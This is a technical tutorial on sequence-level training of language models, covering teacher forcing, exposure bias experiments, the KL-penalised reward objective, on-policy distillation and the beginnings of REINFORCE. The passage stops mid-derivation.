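# Training Language Models on Whole-Sequence Rewards: Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning

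## Maximum likelihood, sequence rewards and text generation as a decision process

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually train these models to predict the next token in existing texts. Sequence-level training is a later stage that uses a single score for each complete output, such as a translation or the solution to a mathematics problem, and makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

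The two relevant families of algorithms come from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards. Policy gradient methods directly raise or lower the probability of an output, depending on whether it scored better or worse than expected. Soft Q-learning methods learn to estimate the reward still to come after each possible token, then turn those estimates into probabilities. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, sorted the literature by type of algorithm and found that it concentrated on policy gradients, while value-based methods, which include soft Q-learning, remained largely unexplored.

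Policy gradient methods and soft Q-learning differ in how the model learns, but they mostly start from the same criticisms of next-token prediction and the same view of what the model should learn instead.

### Next-token prediction and teacher forcing

Nearly all current language models are autoregressive: they produce text from left to right, one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response, and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix, meaning the response tokens before position $t$. The probability of the whole response is then a product of next-token probabilities:

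$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This factorisation is exact, since any probability distribution over sequences can be written this way. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model.

Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model's parameters to make a set of reference texts as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign gives the cross-entropy loss, which training minimises:

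$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short reference text the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The text then has probability 0.09, and the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 2.41. The second token accounts for most of the loss and most of the correction. At each position, the gradient with respect to the model's raw scores (the logits) is the predicted distribution minus a vector with a 1 at the reference token and 0s elsewhere, so a token that the model already predicts with probability 0.9 produces only a small gradient. The usual pipeline, as Yang and colleagues describe it, uses this loss first in pre-training on huge text collections and then in supervised fine-tuning on curated pairs of instructions and responses.

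In the formula, the model always conditions on the reference prefix, a practice called teacher forcing. Even if the model would have written a different second word, it predicts the third word using the reference's second word. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal et al., 2016) traces the term to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser and treats it as another name for maximum likelihood training of recurrent networks, the usual text generators before transformers.

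Teacher forcing is also very convenient. Because the whole reference text is available in advance, one pass through the network scores every position in it (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*), whereas generating a text of the same length takes one step per token. Every position also supplies a learning signal, while a sequence-level score is one number for the whole output.

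### Two complaints

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, made the case for doing so on two grounds.

One is exposure bias, the mismatch between training on reference prefixes and generating from the model's own prefixes. RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7*, an introduction to sequence-level training, gives an example in which the reference translation is "Birds are resting on branches" and the model starts with "The birds are put". The model must then continue from a prefix unlike anything in the reference texts, where training has never corrected its predictions. Lamb and colleagues describe the concern that small errors will compound, because each one becomes part of the context for the next prediction.

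If a model matched the distribution of the reference texts exactly, its own prefixes would have the same distribution as the reference prefixes, and there would be no mismatch. The size of the problem in real models is therefore an empirical question, which several groups have since tested.

The other complaint is that likelihood is not the score that people care about. Evaluators judge the finished translation, but the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to each reference token. If the reference has "begins" and the model gave that word 0.2, the loss is the same whether the other 0.8 went to "starts" or to "bananas". The reference texts also vary in quality. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model of human text should represent the misconception,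 but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers, which is the frequency that maximum likelihood training pulls it towards.

A training method could address either of these two complaints without the other, although papers often treat them as one. It could let the model continue from its own prefixes and still score each token against a reference. Or it could score whole sequences but learn only from texts that people wrote.

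### What serves as a reward

A sequence-level reward $R(x,y)$ is a single number for a complete output $y$ to a prompt $x$. Early work used metrics that compare the output with a human reference by counting n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive words. BLEU, the standard metric for translation, measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of these shares for $n = 1$ to $4$ and multiplies it by a penalty for outputs that are too short. ROUGE-2, a metric for summaries, measures recall, the share of the reference's two-word runs that also occur in the output.

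The news data that Ranzato and colleagues used includes the headline "greece risks bankruptcy without radical action". If a model produces "greece risks bankruptcy without reform", four of the output's five words match, as do three of its four two-word runs, two of its three three-word runs and one of its two four-word runs. The geometric mean of 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2 is about 0.67, and the penalty for being one word short lowers BLEU to about 0.55. ROUGE-2 is 3/5, because the output contains three of the reference's five two-word runs. If the model instead produces "athens could go broke unless it acts fast", the output scores zero on both metrics, even though it is a decent headline. RBC Borealis also criticizes BLEU for rating valid paraphrases poorly.

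A learned preference model avoids the comparison with a fixed reference. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second neural network learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, people should prefer each one half the time. If the first scores one point higher, they should prefer it about 73% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. The data are also noisy. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) cite two projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. They also warn that a language model trained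 against a preference model can exploit inputs on which the preference model is wrong.

Automatic checks are the third common source of rewards. A program compares a final answer with the known solution, or runs generated code against tests, and returns pass or fail. Yang and colleagues group these as rule-based or verifiable rewards, and also list using another language model as a judge. Checking the final answer is reliable for judging the answer itself, but it gives full reward to a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning.

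None of these rewards has a usable gradient with respect to the text. BLEU can be computed for any sentence, but words are discrete, so a word can't be changed slightly to improve the score. Reinforcement learning can still use these rewards because it needs only the score, not the gradient that ordinary training by backpropagation requires.

### Generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a problem as a sequence of states, actions and rewards, called a Markov decision process. Text generation fits this description. This section and later ones use a toy example small enough to calculate by hand. There are two tokens, a and b, and every output is two tokens long. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen model from which fine-tuning starts, picks b with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever came before. The output "bb" gets a reward of 1 and the other three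 outputs get 0.

| Part of the process | In text generation | In the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens written so far | Nothing yet, "a" or "b" |
| Action | The next token | a or b |
| Transition | Append the token to the text | Choosing b after "b" gives "bb" |
| Reward | Zero until the last token, then $R(x,y)$ | 1 on completing "bb", otherwise 0 |
| Policy | The model's next-token probabilities | At the start of training, b with probability 0.1 |

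In text generation, the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so all the randomness lies in the policy. This is unusual, since in robotics or games the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. RBC Borealis points out that because the "environment" is just the model's own growing text, training can return to any prefix and try as many continuations as the computing budget allows. In conversations, however, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* that when the model finishes its turn, the next state also includes the user's new message, which the model did not choose.

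Some work uses a coarser description that treats the entire response as one action, with no intermediate states. *From r to Q\** (2024) uses this one-action view for standard preference training, then redefines the problem token by token. The expected reward is the same in both views, but the token-level view also lets us ask how good a half-finished output is.

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected reward from prefix $s$ onwards if policy $\pi$ generates the rest of the text. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward if token $a$ is chosen at prefix $s$ and $\pi$ generates the rest. When there are no intermediate rewards and transitions are deterministic, the Q-value of a token that does not end the text equals the value of the prefix it creates. The value of a prefix is the average of its Q-values, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

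In the toy case, the value of the prefix "b" under the reference policy is 0.1, because the second token will also be b one time in ten. At the start, choosing b therefore has a Q-value of 0.1 and choosing a has a Q-value of 0, so the value of the empty prefix is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A token's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the prefix, which for an initial b is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. These numbers show that the first b makes the reward more likely, which the reward itself does not show because it arrives one step later. In a real training run, such values are not given, so the algorithm has to estimate them or work without them.

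Learning is on-policy when the outputs used for training come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from another source, such as an older copy of the model or a human writer. Strictly on-policy learning is less common than the term suggests. Han and Hu explain that large systems generate text and compute gradients with different software, which can give slightly different token probabilities from identical parameters. Systems that generate and train at the same time also learn from samples that are a few updates old. The standard correction weights each sample by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. If the current model gives "bb" a probability of 0.05 and the older model that produced it gave 0.01, the sample gets a weight of 5.

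On-policy training on a sequence-level reward addresses both complaints, since the model learns from its own prefixes and from the score that matters. Off-policy training also learns from that score, but how well it prepares the model for its own prefixes depends on whose texts it uses. It also needs texts of varying quality. RBC Borealis considers the case where the only data are human translations, each of which counts as perfect by definition. Every text then gets the same reward, so raising probabilities in proportion to reward is the same as maximum likelihood training.

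Training a model from scratch on reward alone doesn't work either. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words, a random model has essentially no chance of producing a sensible translation, so it would never receive a reward it could usefully learn from. Sequence-level training therefore nearly always starts with a model that maximum likelihood training has already made competent.

### Reward with a penalty for drifting

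The obvious objective is expected reward, but Korbak and colleagues stress that the model that maximises it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or spreads it over the top scorers if there is a tie. In the toy case, the model would write "bb" every time. They call this distribution collapse, and argue that neither better exploration nor a better reward would prevent it, because variety does not increase the objective. They also cite reports of less fluent and less diverse text in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks.

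Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even in translation, though they grant that there is a case for wanting only the best output. The distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that draw on all of it often find better outputs than picking the most probable one. Rafailov and colleagues add that, when the reward is learned, the preference model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from that text is optimising an unreliable score.

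The usual remedy charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference policy considers unlikely. If the policy gives any probability to an output that the reference policy rules out entirely, the divergence is infinite. With a weight $\beta$ on this penalty, the objective for each prompt becomes

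$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty can also be written as a sum over tokens. Yuan and colleagues write the objective in both forms.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation (which Rafailov and colleagues give in full) takes only a few lines. Both terms are averages over outputs from $\pi$, so they combine into one. With $R$, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as shorthand for the reward and the two probabilities of an output $y$,

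$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{R/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all outputs. It sums instead to some number $Z(x)$, so dividing by that number makes it a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

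Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and the objective's maximum value is $\beta \log Z(x)$.

The best policy's probability for each output is the reference policy's probability multiplied by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the toy case with $\beta = 0.5$, the output "bb" gets a factor of $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.39$ and the others get a factor of 1.

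| Output | Reference probability | Reward | After reweighting | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.81 | 0 | 0.810 | 76.1% |
| ab | 0.09 | 0 | 0.090 | 8.5% |
| ba | 0.09 | 0 | 0.090 | 8.5% |
| bb | 0.01 | 1 | 0.074 | 6.9% |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 1.064 | 100% |

The optimum raises the probability of "bb" from 1% to about 6.9%. Its objective is about 0.031, compared with 0.01 for the unchanged reference policy. Always writing "bb", the only output with a reward, would score lower than both. The divergence would be $\log(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$, the penalty half of that, and the objective 1 − 2.3 = −1.3. The optimal probability of "bb" depends strongly on the weight $\beta$. It is 99.6% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.2% at $\beta = 5$. The three outputs without a reward keep their proportions to one another at every $\beta$.

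Adding the same constant to the reward of every output to a prompt changes nothing, because it multiplies every entry by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. The arbitrary zero point of a preference model therefore has no effect.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. They go on to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models altogether. One need not follow them that far to use their more practical point, which is that a training run can go wrong in two separate ways: the target distribution can be a bad one, or the algorithm can fail to reach a good one. When a policy gradient method and a soft Q-learning method both use this objective with the same reward and the same $\beta$, they have the same target, and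 a difference in their results has to come from how well each approximates it. (Neither may reach it exactly. The derivation allows $\pi$ to be any distribution at all, and a real network can represent only some of them.)

### Why the formula is not an algorithm

$Z$ is easy to compute when there are only four possible outputs. For text, Ranzato and colleagues give the number of candidates as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. Their figures of about ten thousand words and sentences of 10 to 30 words give between $10^{40}$ and $10^{120}$ outputs for a single prompt, and modern models write far longer responses. Computing $Z$ requires a probability and a reward for every output.

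Sampling is of limited help in computing $Z(x)$. Because $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over outputs from the reference policy, one can estimate it by drawing some outputs and taking the mean. In the toy case, however, a batch of ten samples contains no "bb" about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then exactly 1, as if there were no reward. If one "bb" turns up, the estimate is 1.64, while the true value is 1.064. The estimate gets worse as good outputs become rarer and $\beta$ gets smaller, because most of the sum then comes from a few outputs that the sample will probably miss. Rafailov and colleagues also say that the sum takes a lot of computation to estimate.

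They found a way round it for preference data. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$R = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. With a single response per prompt, the term does not cancel, so a method has to estimate or learn it.

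Knowing $Z(x)$ is not enough to generate text from $\pi^*$. A language model needs the probability of the next token, and under $\pi^*$ the probability that an output starts with b is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that start with b. Each new prefix needs its own sum. Soft Q-learning trains a network to estimate the logarithms of these sums, which act as values for the prefixes. Policy gradient methods don't compute the sums. They sample outputs from the current policy, score them and adjust the probabilities in small steps.

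## Exposure bias put to the test

How much harm exposure bias does depends on whether a model can recover from its first mistake. If it usually recovers, the mismatch between training and generation hardly matters.

Robotics researchers had already met this problem. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, such as a driver, from records of what the expert did in each situation. The records cover only the situations a good driver gets into, so a program that drifts towards the edge of the road has no examples of how to steer back. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, show that teacher forcing is this kind of imitation learning, with prefixes as the situations and next tokens as the actions.

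### The worst case

Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert's choice at a rate of $\epsilon$ per step in situations the expert visits. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), the learner's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$. The chance that the learner makes a mistake at some point is at most $T\epsilon$, and in the worst case it then does badly on every remaining step, which adds at most $T$ to its total penalty.

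They prove a second bound for a learner whose error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to. The extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1 and the bound becomes $T\epsilon$.

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the first bound is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$ and the second is $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. These values aren't directly comparable, because $\epsilon$ is the error rate on reference prefixes in the first bound and on the model's own prefixes in the second. A model that errs once in a thousand tokens on reference prefixes may err far more often on its own. Training on the model's own prefixes targets the error rate that determines the cost, but doesn't by itself cut the cost from 10 to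 0.1. If the expert can't repair a slip either, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the second bound no better than the first.

Some tasks do come close to the worst case. Ross and colleagues quote a formula by Kääriäinen for the expected number of mistakes in one such task, and the same formula applies to a model that copies its previous token. Suppose the correct output is a hundred a's, and the model repeats its previous token with probability 0.999 and otherwise switches between a and b. After one slip, it copies the wrong letter until a second slip switches it back. The expected number of wrong tokens is about 4.7, compared with 0.1 if each slip affected only one token.

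Errors in ordinary prose do less harm than this, since a sentence with one odd word can still end sensibly. If each error spoiled three tokens on average before the model recovered, the expected number of spoiled tokens would be 0.3. The quadratic bound allows for a model that never recovers, and we can't determine from the mathematics whether language models behave that way.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for every situation that came up, and the learner trains on these new examples along with the earlier ones before acting again. This requires an expert who can respond to any situation. Reference texts can't provide this, because they contain the right next word only for their own prefixes.

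### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to get a similar benefit from reference texts alone. At each position during training, their method chooses at random whether to continue the prefix with the reference token or with one the model has just generated. Early on, it nearly always uses the reference token, because an untrained model produces nonsense. The share of the model's own tokens then rises on a schedule. However, the loss at position $t$ is always the negative log-probability of the reference's token $t$, whatever the prefix, as the algorithm in *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) makes explicit.

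In image captioning, scheduled sampling raised BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100) from 28.8 to 30.6, and Bengio and colleagues used it in the entry that won a 2015 captioning competition. A model that always trained on its own tokens scored 11.2. A model trained with random words mixed in, instead of its own, scored 29.2, so some of the gain may come from training on noisier input.

The weakness is that the target words stay fixed whatever the model writes. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference sentence is "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", its next target is still the fifth word of the reference, "walk", so training pushes it towards "I took a walk walk", whereas a human expert would have put a full stop after the first "walk".

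Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that more data would not solve this. His proof uses sequences of two symbols. Suppose half of the reference texts are "New York" and the other half are "Los Angeles". If the model always sees its own first word during training, that word is independent of the reference text that supplies the target. After "New", the target is "York" half the time and "Angeles" half the time. The best prediction under this objective gives each ending a probability of 0.5 whatever the first word is, so half of the outputs are "New Angeles" or "Los York". If a fair coin decides whether the model sees its own first word or the reference one, a quarter of the outputs are still wrong.

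Statisticians call such an objective inconsistent, meaning that a model trained on it would not recover the true distribution even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Maximum likelihood training would recover it, given a flexible enough model. Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling had worked in captioning partly because training stopped before it converged.

He thought the real cause was the likelihood objective itself. Maximum likelihood training penalises a model heavily for giving a real text almost no probability but only lightly for giving some probability to nonsense, so a model that can't match the data exactly spreads its probability too widely. On this account, poor samples come mostly from the objective, which was the second complaint, and changing the prefixes would not fix them.

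### What the early experiments found

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether exposure bias is a serious problem. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue prefixes taken from real text and from its own output. If exposure bias is serious, the model should continue real text much better than its own output, and the gap should grow with the length of the prefix.

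With prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, real prefixes had an advantage of about 1% or less over model-written ones on automatic metrics. Human raters also scored the continuations from 0 to 5, judging quality before they saw the prefix. At 60 tokens, quality averaged 3.61 after real prefixes and 3.59 after model-written ones. Scores for how well the continuation fitted its prefix averaged 3.93 and 3.80, a gap of about 3%, although a badly written prefix is also harder to fit. Neither gap clearly grew with prefix length.

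He and colleagues also fed the model real prefixes with the words shuffled. BLEU scores were 6–10% higher after intact prefixes than after shuffled ones, but the effect faded as the model generated more text. They called this self-recovery, and the worst-case bound doesn't account for it. They acknowledge that a model that ignored its context altogether would easily pass their main test while writing terrible text.

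Arora and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different measure. They had the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continue Wikipedia prompts up to a length of 512 tokens. At each step they measured how far its predictions were from those of an "oracle", a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. If errors did not accumulate, the total error over $T$ steps would be $T$ times the average error on reference prefixes. The actual total grew almost quadratically with length. It exceeded the no-accumulation figure by 61% when the model always picked the most probable token, by 70% under beam search (which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable), and by 39% when the model sampled.

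The near-quadratic growth resembles the worst case, but the totals are far smaller. At 512 tokens, the upper bound is 512 times the no-accumulation figure, while Arora and colleagues found totals of roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times that figure. The results also depend heavily on decoding. Always picking the most probable token produced text in which about 90% of four-token runs were repeats, compared with 19% for sampling from the same model. The experiments by He and colleagues mainly used sampling, which may explain part of the disagreement. The oracle may also be a poor judge of how to continue garbled text, since it had never trained on such text either.

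Recovery can fail in machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models on medical texts and tested them on other kinds, including software documentation, laws, subtitles and the Koran. They counted hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source. The hallucination rate was 1–2% on medical texts and 33–35% on the others. For a verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth, one model produced "Do not drive or use machines", a typical warning in medicine leaflets.

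To find out why, Wang and Sennrich compared the token-by-token probabilities that a model assigned to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only at the first few positions, and after that the probabilities were similar. Once a hallucination has started, the source sentence does little to return the model to the correct translation, much as in the copying task.

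Wang and Sennrich then applied minimum risk training, in which the model generates several translations of each sentence and training shifts probability towards those with higher BLEU. Hallucinations on unfamiliar texts fell from 35% to 29% in one setup and from 33% to 26% in another, while BLEU on medical texts barely changed. They attribute the improvement to reduced exposure bias. But with minimum risk training the model learns both from its own prefixes and from a score for the whole translation, so we can't tell from this experiment which change helped.

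### Measurements on large models

Some researchers still object to teacher forcing. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained only on correct prefixes never learns to recover from its mistakes. Self-recovery suggests that this claim is too strong for ordinary prose, but writing a long mathematical solution is a harder test of recovery than writing the next twenty words of an encyclopedia article.

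Much of the recent evidence comes from distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model. Usually, the student trains by teacher forcing on texts that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at every prefix. The teacher can do this for any prefix, so it has the same role as the expert in DAgger.

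In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter student's next-token predictions after its own reasoning with its predictions after the reasoning of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-120b. The two sets of predictions drifted further apart as the reasoning got longer. The teacher's predictions after the two kinds of reasoning drifted apart in the same way. Wang, Yan and colleagues call this second effect reversed exposure bias, because the student's prefixes are unfamiliar to the teacher. Their measure probably overstates both effects, since two sound solutions to the same problem would also have different next words.

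*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which a teacher with 4 billion parameters took over partway through a 0.6-billion-parameter student's solutions to mathematics problems. The teacher reached the right answer less often when the student's part was longer, and its success rate soon fell most of the way to the student's. This comes close to measuring $u$, the harm that remains after an expert takes over. That harm seems to be large in mathematical reasoning, so early mistakes can greatly reduce the chance of success even for a model that has learned to recover.

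Compressed models show the clearest breakdown. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed models to fewer than three bits per weight, then repaired the damage with teacher-forced distillation. On average, the repaired models kept 82% of their original performance on short questions that required no text generation, but only 35% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. One repaired model hit the length limit on 95% of the MATH-500 problems examined, and 70% of its outputs ended in a repeating loop. For the uncompressed original, the figures were 27% and 12%. Exposure bias is a plausible explanation, although problems with longer solutions also tend to be harder, and the models always picked the most probable token, which encourages loops.

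Exposure bias can also be reduced without training on the model's own prefixes. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define exposure bias as the student's average divergence from the teacher on the student's prefixes minus its average divergence on the teacher's prefixes. They compared soft labels, which are the teacher's full next-token distributions, with hard labels, which are single tokens drawn from those distributions. Adding hard labels to soft ones made the student fit the teacher worse on the teacher's prefixes, but it reduced exposure bias by more, so benchmark scores improved.

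Their explanation divides a text into "bridges", where only one token will do, and "gardens", where several are fine. Changing a plus to a minus in a derivation ruins everything after it, while changing "excellent" to "great" in a conversation usually does no harm. Hard labels concentrate the student's probability on the teacher's token, which is safer on a bridge, and soft labels preserve variety in a garden. For a student with 3 billion parameters, the average score on four reasoning benchmarks was 51.9 with soft labels, 52.5 with hard labels and 53.6 with a fixed mixture. The mixture also beat on-policy distillation by 1.43% on average with roughly a tenth of the training compute, even though every prefix in its training data came from the teacher.

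In another setting, training on the model's own choices did worse than teacher forcing. *S2LMR* (Hu and Ji, 2026) studied a retriever, a model that picks relevant passages from a long document one after another instead of writing text. One version trained on its own earlier picks and another on the correct earlier picks. As the number of candidate passages rose from 100 to 400,000, the first version's failure rate on its first pick rose from 0.4% to 10%, while the second version's stayed below 3%.

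The first pick doesn't depend on earlier picks, so a poor prefix at test time can't be the cause. Hu and Ji blame the training signal. After a wrong pick, the correct next passage no longer follows from what the model has retrieved, which is the same misalignment that occurs in scheduled sampling. The task also needs only three picks, and with $T = 3$ the bound $T^2\epsilon$ is only three times $T\epsilon$. Exposure bias can't build up much over three steps, so noisy targets can easily do more harm.

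### Own prefixes without a reward

On-policy distillation makes it possible to separate the two complaints about maximum likelihood training. The student generates a response $y$, and training maximises

$$J(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$$

This is the KL-penalised objective from the previous section with no reward, a weight $\beta$ of 1, and the teacher in place of the reference policy. The optimal student is an exact copy of the teacher. Huszár had considered this direction of the KL divergence ideal for producing realistic samples but impractical. It requires the probability of the model's outputs under the true distribution, and a dataset contains only examples from that distribution. When the target distribution is a teacher model, this probability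 can be computed for any text.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* explains that, in practice, training treats the sampled prefix as fixed and adjusts each token according to the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. This doesn't require a score for the finished answer. If the student gave a token 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is $\log(0.1/0.5) \approx -1.6$, and the token becomes less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the signal is about +0.5.

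This works well. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 68.7 on five mathematics and programming benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter student's average rose from 38.9 to 55.3. The gain doesn't measure the harm from exposure bias, because the student also learned new skills from the teacher. In a smaller student, training on only the first 30% of each response worked about as well as training on all of it, while training on only the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. Later prefixes contain more of the student's mistakes, and the teacher's guidance is less useful there.

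Chen and colleagues also used on-policy distillation on their compressed models. On MATH-500, the models went from keeping 35% of their original performance to keeping 70%, while continuing the teacher-forced training for the same number of steps helped much less. The model that had been looping on 70% of problems now looped on 17%. But Chen and colleagues also rewarded correct final answers, so their experiment combines the two remedies, as minimum risk training does.

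The teacher's log-probability can be treated as a reward, and the update has the form of a policy gradient. But this reward does not depend on whether the answer is right. If the teacher assigns a low probability to a correct solution, training pushes the student away from it, whereas a sequence-level reward for correctness would push the student toward it.

The table sorts training methods by where the prefixes come from and what supplies the learning signal:

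| | A target for each token | A reward for the whole output |
|---|---|---|
| **Prefixes from existing texts** | Maximum likelihood training; distillation on the teacher's texts | Off-policy training on scored texts; Direct Preference Optimization on stored pairs |
| **Prefixes from the model itself** | On-policy distillation; scheduled sampling, with mixed prefixes and misaligned targets | Policy gradients on fresh samples; minimum risk training |

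Methods lower in the table address exposure bias, and methods further right address the other complaint. Minimum risk training does both. On-policy distillation addresses only exposure bias, so exposure bias alone is not a sufficient argument for reinforcement learning.

Training on a reward still has advantages over distillation. Distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student, and the strongest models have no such teacher. People can't supply the right next token for every prefix a model might write, but they can often judge the finished text, and a program can check a final answer. A reward can also favour an output better than anything the teacher would usually produce, whereas distillation stops improving the student once it matches the teacher.

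## MIXER: training text generators on BLEU and ROUGE with REINFORCE

BLEU and ROUGE have no usable gradient, so Ranzato and colleagues trained on them in 2015 with REINFORCE, the earliest policy gradient algorithm. Williams introduced it for small networks with random units in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). The name stands for its update rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". In current terms, the change to a parameter is the product of the learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the gradient of the log-probability of the output the model sampled.

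### The gradient of the expected reward

The expected reward for a prompt is a sum over all possible outputs:

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

The score of a given text doesn't depend on the model's parameters. Only the probabilities do, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x)$$

This sum has far too many terms to compute. Sampling from the model would estimate it if each term contained the factor $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ supplies that factor:

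$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y) \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, give the same derivation for general sequences of actions. The model writes an output, and a program scores it. This reward is only a number that multiplies the gradient, which ordinary backpropagation computes.

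The formula becomes simpler at the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns logits into probabilities. Write $o_t$ for the logits at position $t$, $\mathbf{1}(y_t)$ for the vector with a 1 at the sampled word and 0s elsewhere, and $B$ for the baseline. With the negative expected reward as the loss $L$, the estimate from one sampled output is

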